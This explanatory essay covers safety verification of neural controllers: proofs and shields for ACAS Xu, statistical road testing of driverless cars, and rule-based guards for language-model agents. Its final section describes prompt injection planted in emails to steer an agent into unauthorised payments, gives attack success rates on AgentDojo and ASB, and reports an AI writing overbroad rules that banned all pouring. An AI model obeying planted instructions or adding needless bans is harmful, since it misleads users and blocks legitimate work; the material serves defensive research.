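| Do not climb | Proved | 21 min | – | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 17 min | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.5 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.2 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.1 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
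| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.9 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 3.7 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.5 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute when the network advises a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that the envelope would have prevented.

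The refutations took longer because the tool searched for every region that contains a counterexample instead of stopping at the first one. The regions differ in size, so their number doesn't indicate how often the network would fail in flight. An engineer can use the regions to decide where to add training data or install a fallback.

The two proofs are narrow. A less thorough search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for those networks too. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict", so it doesn't count a failure to warn as unsafe. And the system can switch at the next decision from a proved network to one that failed.

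Testing alone could have missed such faults. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average in simulation, but their analysis found that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space if unlikely gusts occurred.

The eight aircraft analyses took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. For a cruise-control network, the tool took between 47 and 300 seconds. Once an engineer has proved an envelope, a shield can use its rule without this computation, and would also work for the six networks that failed. This example therefore supports Shi and colleagues' claim that shields take fewer resources, although both approaches need a proved envelope first.

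### Keeping the table where the network fails

A network that fails the proof in some regions may still be useful in the others. An engineer can use the network where the verifier has confirmed the rule and a trusted controller everywhere else. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) designed a version of ACAS Xu this way, with the original lookup table as the trusted controller. Their design is the forerunner of Christensen and colleagues' design, which corrects errors at single grid points.

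Damour and colleagues require the network to agree with the table rather than satisfy a rule about motion. They divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box, a verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere in it. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the corners. If not, the system stores that part of the table and uses it whenever the aircraft's state falls in the box. A fast approximate verifier checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes, and two exact solvers, one of them Reluplex, took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it couldn't decide.

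Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs matched the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of inputs. The networks took up 122 and 218 MB, and the stored parts of the table took up only 162 and 39 kB. Together they use 97% and 95% less memory than the full table, which takes up about 4 GB. The networks are surprisingly large, since the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues studied fit into less than 3 MB.

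Each stored box takes 24 bytes, so 162 kB corresponds to about 6,750 of the 304,000 boxes, or 2.2%, and 39 kB to about 0.5%. The original paper's text gives a smaller figure of about 4 kB for both designs. More boxes pass than the agreement rates might suggest because the test accepts more than one advisory where the table's advice changes. If the table lists "strong left" at one corner of a box and "strong right" at another, the network may give either anywhere in the box.

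The analysis covers only one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder, with no vertical separation. Damour and colleagues argue that this is usually the worst case, because the table's decisions are similar at lower speeds. That is a weak basis for a safety argument, because most of the collisions Bak and Tran later found involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder.

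Covering all the speeds in the table would require 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If the same share failed, the stored boxes would take about 8 to 33 MB, which is still small. The bottleneck would be the exact solvers, which would need at least eight months at the same rate. Today's verifiers are much faster, so this figure is more a measure of the problem's size than a prediction.

High average agreement can also hide errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the original ACAS Xu networks with the table. The networks agreed with it on 92% to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. This table has a different grid from the one in earlier work on these networks, so some of the disagreement may come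 from a change of version.

Boniol and colleagues argue for replacing the networks with decision diagrams built from the table. These diagrams test one binary digit of the input at a time and store any repeated pattern only once. For one previous advisory, a table of almost 90 million states becomes a diagram with 483,638 nodes that returns exactly the same advisories. When the desired behaviour already exists as a table, compressing it exactly removes the need to verify or shield a network.

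### Retraining and the remaining human work

Retraining a network affects only the part of the argument that concerns the network. In Vancomycert, the Rocq theorem covers every function that satisfies the rule, so Marabou just has to check the new weights. In VerSAILLE, the envelope and its proof remain valid, but the network analysis, which takes hours, has to be repeated. For the hybrid ACAS Xu, engineers have to recheck every box and replace the stored parts of the table.

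The Rocq theorem holds for any valid set of patient constants, so a new patient requires no new theorem. But the constants also appear in the rule that Marabou checks, so Marabou must check the network again for each new patient. Replacing the one-volume model of the body with a more realistic one would require a new rule and a new proof.

Proving the region safe takes most of the human work, but engineers can sometimes avoid repeating it. Teuber and colleagues reused an existing aircraft envelope, and they point to CESAR, a tool that can synthesise envelopes automatically. Sirman and colleagues hope to generalise their Rocq proof to other systems in which each action's effect rises to a single peak. They don't report using AI to write the proof, so Vancomycert provides no evidence on how much work that would save. Rocq would reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't detect when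 a valid proof describes the wrong way of giving the drug.

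## Testing a driving policy on the road and in simulation

The proofs for aircraft and drug dosing relied on equations for the system being controlled and a short list of inputs, and a driving policy has neither. The car's cameras can produce far more images than anyone could run through the network, and nobody has equations for what a cyclist will do at a junction. Engineers therefore drive the car on roads and in simulators and count the failures. They can do this without the network's weights, but they may have to drive an enormous number of miles.

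### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the zero-failure bound gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 274 million miles. That distance changes little with the year chosen for the human fatality rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives 214 to 272 million miles.

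A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate, or showing that it is lower than that of human drivers, requires even more miles.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
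| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be the better measure. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal, so a car that crashes less often should also cause fewer deaths. Counting crashes reduces the test driving needed from hundreds of millions of miles to one or two million, but it assumes that the proportion of crashes that are fatal stays about the same. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, and an automated car may have a different ratio.

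### What 271 million driverless miles show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities.

That is close to 275 million, but those miles included a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. With one death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human benchmark. Any further death would raise the limit.

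The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. The national rate is calculated by counting each death once and dividing the total by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes of all kinds per million miles, or 3.3 if each vehicle involved is counted separately. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

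For commoner outcomes, the evidence is much stronger.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. They account for random variation in those counts but treat the benchmark as exact. The first row is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

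The benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Waymo's safety comparison also depends on which crashes it counts. It includes only those in which another road user or object touches the Waymo, because police data leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash that the comparison excludes because nothing touched the Waymo. The car, which wasn't approved for freeways, took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through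 a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has no stake in Waymo, did its own count. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered across all companies. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the incidents kept, so the reduction has an interval of roughly 59% to 75% from chance alone. It was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS and Waymo studies used different outcomes and periods, and the gap between their results is a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

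Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

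None of this refutes Kalra and Paddock's argument that test-driving couldn't establish a car's safety before its release, because most of Waymo's evidence comes from a service that was already carrying the public.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers commonly require a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, so the aircraft requirement is about 270 times stricter.

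Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10⁹ hours takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years for one system. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that no statistical method could make this practical. They also rejected reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from the pattern of past ones as programmers fix bugs, because these still need too much testing.

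The other shortcut is to combine separately written programs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and a system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the system fails at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and testing each program takes only 300,000 hours. But both teams may have misread the same requirement. If that makes the programs fail together once in ten million hours, the system misses its target by a factor of 100, and a test of 300,000 hours has only a 3% chance of revealing the shared failure. Showing that the failures are independent at such low rates takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid.

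*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) likewise found that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are fairly modest. Ashmore is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The difficulty depends on the reliability target, since a fleet can realistically complete three million test hours but not three billion.

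### Making rare events common

A simulator can run faster than a real car and, more importantly, lets an engineer choose what happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, then reweights the results to correct for the added frequency.

Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 a pedestrian steps into the road, and that, independently, in one in 1,000 the car ahead brakes hard. When both happen, the policy crashes half the time. The true crash probability is

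0.001 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Now let each event happen in half of the simulated encounters. One run in eight ends in a crash, but each crash must count for less, because the simulator made it more likely. Its weight is the real probability of the events divided by the simulated one, (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. If 125 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is

125 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need around 286 million runs for the same precision.

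The engineer has to know which events to make more common. If low sun also blinded the camera and caused a crash in one encounter in 100,000, and the altered simulation left this frequency unchanged, 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of including no such crash. The estimate would then still be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, with a calculated error of 8%, though the true probability would be 21 times higher.

Researchers can also train the surrounding traffic to create the dangerous events. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues did this with simulated vehicles around a real automated car on test tracks. They reported that it made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

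### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a policy fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in a measured distance. It receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each disturbance, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A single sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds a penalty of 9.2, while three separate faults of 1 in 100 add a total of 13.8. The penalties therefore steer the algorithm toward a crash that needs only the single fault.

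*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. A search based on deep reinforcement learning found collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulator calls.

The crash rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely crash. If the search finds one sequence of events with a probability of 10⁻⁴, there may be another 1,000 sequences with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, which together are ten times as likely. A search that finds no crashes doesn't put an upper limit on the crash rate, because its runs aren't a random sample of normal driving.

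When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash and 82% in the role of the other driver. These results don't cover crashes that only an automated car would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

Statistical model checking does estimate a rate. It runs the policy repeatedly from randomly drawn conditions, checks each run against a precisely stated property, and uses a statistical bound to decide how many runs are enough. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance δ of being further off, it is sufficient to make

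n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 runs, whatever the size of the network. For ε = 10⁻⁶, it is 1.8 × 10¹², so this general formula is a poor choice for rare crashes.

A sequential test can stop earlier if the engineer only wants to decide between two failure rates. With rates of 0.1% and 1% and a 5% chance of error either way, the test accepts the lower rate after 326 runs without a failure. One failure raises that number by about 254, and two failures at the start are enough to reject the lower rate.

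Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied statistical model checking to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). They tested it on Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid must reach a finish line without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail at random. Because the network chooses every action, these failures are the only source of uncertainty, and repeated runs can estimate the chance of a crash.

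*TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate in more realistic traffic. It ran the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The module crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, over 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate that high to within 20% would take about 23,000 miles of driving, compared with 52 million miles for the human rate.

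### When a mile counts for less

The TeraSim experiment gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so its result excludes crashes caused by perception errors. More runs give a more precise estimate of the simulator's crash rate, but that rate may differ from the rate on the road. Engineers can reduce the risk of such a difference by comparing simulated driving with recorded driving, but crashes are the events with the fewest recordings to compare.

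Road miles aren't independent tests, because all the cars in a fleet run much the same software and can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes. Such shared causes reduce the information that testing provides. If runs come in groups of m, with correlation ρ between runs in the same group, n runs provide as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Counting each mile as a run, with groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, 271 million miles would provide as much information as about 25 million independent miles.

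Roads and service areas also change. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports. Waymo's safety figures come from places with almost no snow, so we can't tell from them how its cars would perform in a northern winter.

Software updates are the most awkward problem, because each one strictly speaking restarts the count of miles without a death. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. Even at that pace, one version would need more than 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. Waymo instead pools the miles of all its versions. This measures the effect of the service as a whole, but a dangerous new version could be on the road for some time before it changed the average.

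### Starting from what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would put a car on the road without earlier evidence that it was safe. A more realistic question is how much road testing adds to that evidence.

Suppose engineers assume that the car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), so each mile without a death shifts the odds towards the lower rate. The number of miles needed to become 95% sure of the lower rate depends on how likely the engineers thought it was before testing.

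| Confidence in the lower rate before driving | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36 million |
| 50% | 142 million |
| 10% | 248 million |

The source acknowledges this dependence and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. The engineers also have to defend their starting figure, which can come from simulation, track tests, inspections or the record of similar cars. If that figure is wrong, the smaller mileage gives them false confidence.

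The same reasoning shows how engineers can keep part of the old evidence after an update. Suppose they have reached 95% confidence and think there is a 2% chance that the update has made a safe car dangerous. Their confidence falls to 93.1%, and they need about 17 million clean miles to restore it, which is roughly a month of Waymo's driving. Replaying recorded situations through the new version can help justify the 2%, since it shows where the two versions act differently. But the other road users in a replay can't react to the new version, so engineers need a simulator again wherever the versions differ.

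### Simple safety layers in driving

A car can also carry a small program that overrides the driving policy. The most familiar example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes when sensors indicate that a collision is close. Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where the equipped car hits the one in front. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so the overall reduction is around one-eighth. Researchers measure the effect from accident records, often combining data from several manufacturers to get enough crashes.

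Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, works more like the shields in earlier sections. It calculates a safe following distance on the assumption that the car in front may brake at up to b_front while the following car accelerates for a reaction time t and then brakes at b or harder:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − v_front²/(2b_front).

If both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with t = 0.5, a = 2, b = 5 and b_front = 8, the minimum safe distance is 29 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 instead of 8, the safe distance is 34 metres, and a follower that keeps only 29 may hit it. Engineers can prove the formula correct, as in the previous section, but they have to measure the braking limits on real vehicles.

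Choosing a backup action is harder in traffic than for a pendulum, because even stopping can be dangerous. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Other drivers were mostly to blame, but the clearest mistakes by Waymo's cars were stops in the wrong place. One car ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. In 2023 a car from Waymo's competitor Cruise moved when it should have stayed still, pulling over after a collision while a woman was still underneath it.

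A layer can need much less testing than the policy it guards. If the policy creates a dangerous situation once in a million miles and the layer fails to resolve one in 100 of them, multiplying the rates gives one unresolved situation in 100 million miles. Three million miles without a dangerous situation and 300 successful trials of the layer on a test track would support the two separate rates. But multiplying them requires the assumption of independence that Butler and Finelli warned about. If one dangerous situation in ten arises because the cameras missed a pedestrian, and the layer relies on the same cameras, the combined rate is about one in nine million miles.

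## Rules around a language-model agent reached only through an API

The formula for a safe following distance works because a car's braking obeys known equations. Nobody has such equations for the software and people that a language-model agent acts on, such as when an assistant reads a user's email and pays bills. The company that runs the model usually keeps its weights secret and sells access through an API, an interface that accepts and returns text. The user can't inspect the model or precisely predict the effects of the agent's actions.

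The model can send a payment only by returning a tool call, which is a request to run a named program with certain arguments, such as an account and an amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request, and the user can add a check before that software runs.

### Why proof and exhaustive testing don't work here

Verifiers need a network's weights, so nobody outside the company that holds them can run one on a model reached only through an API. Even that company would soon run out of memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed bounds on the outputs of a network with 4,096 inputs and one layer of 262,144 units. The weights took about 4 GB of memory and the whole calculation took 27 GB. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed, but Vorobyov and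 Ilyushin tested the method only on simple networks and image classifiers.

Verifiers have so far handled parts of small language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked mainly on GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights, and also verified components for larger models such as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion. Researchers train simplified networks to imitate one layer of a model in a form people can interpret, and Ladner and Althoff checked how closely these networks match the real layer. For a given sentence, they enclosed the layer's inputs for many reworded versions in one set, then proved a limit on how far the imitation could differ from the real layer anywhere in that set.

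Verifiers don't yet scale to full language models. A proposed alternative is to verify each block separately and link the results, which requires every block's possible outputs to fit inside the input set verified for the next block. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the verified set was still about five times too small.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words, for models the size of GPT-2 and the much smaller BERT-tiny. BEAVER, a tool described in *Veriphi* (2026), explores the texts a model could generate and checks them against a constraint. These results are far from proving that an agent will never pay a stranger.

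Exhaustive testing doesn't require access to the model's weights, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible ten-token messages, and running them all at a million a second would take 3 × 10^36 years. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound verifier limited to queries needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. Text can't usefully be rounded to a grid to reduce that number, because removing a single word such as "not" can reverse an instruction. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so one run per message wouldn't be enough.

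Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that standard algorithms can analyse. Their construction covers a one-layer model and starts from a table with a row and a column for every text up to some length. With the same vocabulary and texts of up to two tokens, that table would already have about 10^20 entries.

### A rule for payments

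A rule on tool calls avoids these problems because it doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Suppose a user wants the agent to pay only three approved accounts, and never more than $500 at a time. In a notation close to that of Progent, one of the systems described below, the rule is

allow send_money when recipient is in {landlord, electricity company, Bob} and amount ≤ 500.

The guard allows a payment of $450 to the landlord because it meets both conditions. It blocks a payment of $700 to the landlord because of the amount, and a payment of $20 to an unknown account because of the recipient. When it blocks a payment, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The agent's explanation for the payment makes no difference, since the guard checks only the tool's name and arguments.

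Progent checks any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules, and blocks every call that no rule allows. AgentSpec, another such system, lets calls go ahead unless a rule intervenes. Its example rule checks whether the recipient of a bank transfer is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Forgetting a rule can therefore block a harmless action in Progent but let a harmful one through in AgentSpec.

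### AgentSpec: rules written by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule three parts: a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. Programmers write the conditions as short Python functions. No solver proves that the functions are correct or that the rules cover every danger.

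Wang and colleagues first wrote AgentSpec's rules themselves and tested them on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The researchers report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe cases. The gap between the two figures seems to come from two categories in which the agent ran code without the flaw it had been told to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless.

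In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run of the agent. When a rule requires the user's confirmation, the delay depends on how quickly the user responds.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the coding agent, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the test set. Some rules covered little beyond the examples in the prompt, while others banned too much. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, the model banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it gives the same figure for their precision and lists their recall as 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky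 cases caught, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

### Progent: checking changes to the rules

A fixed list of rules suits a general assistant poorly because each task needs different permissions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more, for instance when an email shows which account to pay.

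That email might also contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Progent therefore uses a logic solver to check whether each proposed policy change would allow any call that the old policy didn't. Lowering the payment limit from $500 to $300 passes automatically, because every payment of at most $300 was already allowed. Adding a fourth account would allow new calls, so it needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval, even if the attacker has completely misled the model that writes the policy.

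On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These tests simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, so they don't measure the benefit of requiring approval. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so this kind of review may be practical for sensitive tasks.

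### VeriGuard: proving the checking program

The solver in Progent can compare two policies but can't check whether either matches what the user wants. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) aims to get closer to the user's intention by having a language model turn a plain-English request into a checking program and a formal specification of what that program must do. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the program, and then passes it to Nagini, a verifier for Python code.

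For the payment rule, the formal statement could be that whenever the program returns "allow", the recipient is on the list and the amount is at most 500. Nagini tries to prove this for every possible recipient and amount. If the program checked only the amount, the proof would fail and the language model would have to correct the program.

The proof covers only part of the process. A language model wrote the formal statement, so the user still has to confirm that the statement expresses the request. At run time, a language model also extracts the recipient and amount from the agent's text. If it extracts $500 instead of $5,000, the verified program will approve the payment. This extraction also takes much longer than comparing two numbers.

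VeriGuard stopped every attack in the ASB benchmark for agents built on each of four language models. A simpler guard, which only asked a language model whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard, with averages of 57% to 85% compared with 40% to 68% for the simpler guard. In an experiment that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the formal proof was added. The ASB results are therefore no evidence that the proof stops additional attacks, though the proof may prevent errors that the benchmark doesn't contain.

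The guard's response to a violation also affects how many tasks are completed and how many attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task after any violation stopped all attacks but left no tasks completed. Blocking only the offending tool call raised completion to 44.6%. Explaining the violation and asking for a new plan, without blocking anything, raised it to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Combining the block with the explanation completed 63.3% of tasks and let no attacks succeed.

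| System and test | Unsafe result without guard | With guard | Tasks completed without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% by type of hazard | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | – | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | – | About the same |
| VeriGuard, ASB, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 0% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| VeriGuard, ASB, Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 0% | 89.0% | 85.1% |

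The VeriGuard rows show how many tasks the agent completed during attacks. A guard can raise this number by keeping the agent on its original task, but it sometimes lowers it by blocking useful actions. Overall, the number rose for Gemini and fell for Claude. The rows can't be used to rank the three systems, because the tests and agents differ.

### Stronger rules in 2026

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use a guard to check every tool call against it. When the guard denies a call, it can report which rule the call broke. Alternatively, without using the language model, a program can search for a similar call that keeps the user's intention and prove that the policy permits it.

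The evaluation used five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, on the τ²-bench benchmark. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. With explanations, task success didn't change significantly. Zero violations is the expected result, because the same policy blocked the calls and defined the violations. It is good evidence that the guard works as designed, but not that the policy forbids the right things.

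Other systems use more of the agent's history. FORGE, introduced in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can trace where a piece of information came from, even if it has passed through several agents. A user could then forbid every agent from paying an account number that originally came from an email. *ActGov* (2026) combines permissions for the current task with rules about earlier actions. It uses a language model to extract certain facts, such as the origin of an argument, but fixed rules determine the decision. This limits the model's influence, though a wrongly extracted fact can still lead to a wrong decision.

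Such rules work only if the system records the facts they refer to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied rules about sequences of actions to recorded attacks from two benchmarks and found that the rules' value depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the rule language could express. For example, a system can't enforce a rule about where an account number came from if the log doesn't include its origin.

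Simple guards can be useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python checks on a call's arguments and the state of a database. These checks could raise task success because they blocked mistaken database changes that the agent wouldn't have noticed and couldn't have repaired later.

### Safe actions and safe outcomes

The $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so ten permitted payments could add up to $5,000. To limit the total, the guard has to remember earlier payments. Let S be the amount sent so far today and v the proposed payment. With a daily limit of $1,000, the rule is

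allow the payment only if S + v ≤ 1,000.

S starts each day at zero, and no permitted payment can raise it above 1,000. S ≤ 1,000 is therefore an invariant, like the pendulum's safe region, and it holds whatever the language model does. The guard can guarantee this outcome only because it can calculate the sum itself. The guarantee also requires that every payment go through the guard, and that the guard finish updating S before it considers the next payment.

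*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) determines which policies a guard of this kind can enforce without interfering with an agent that obeys them. A violation of such a policy must happen at a definite moment, and the guard must be able to recognise it from the actions so far. The daily limit qualifies, because a particular payment would exceed it. The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't qualify, because the guard can't determine at the time of the payment whether the confirmation will come, and it can't take the payment back afterwards. An engineer could instead use a different policy that requires the confirmation before the payment.

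Some rules depend on what a text means. If an agent must never email personal data to an unapproved address, a program can check the address exactly, but a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether the message contains personal data. The judge will make mistakes. A stricter setting misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless messages, and Ray shows that the information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be. Calibration on past examples can guarantee a low average miss rate if future violations resemble past ones. If the judge is poor, achieving that rate may require blocking every message.

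Most outcomes that matter to a user depend on facts outside the guard's records. An agent could pay the same electricity bill twice without exceeding the $500 limit or the daily limit. A rule that compares invoice numbers could prevent this, but it would not stop the agent from paying a bill that the company had miscalculated. To guarantee that the user pays only what they owe, the guard would need a reliable model of the company, the contract and the meter.

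Blocking an action isn't always safe either. Unlike the pendulum's shield, an agent's guard usually has no proven backup action, so it can only block. If the agent cancels an old insurance policy and the guard then blocks the payment for a new one because the insurer isn't on the list, the user is left uninsured even though the guard permitted every action the agent took.

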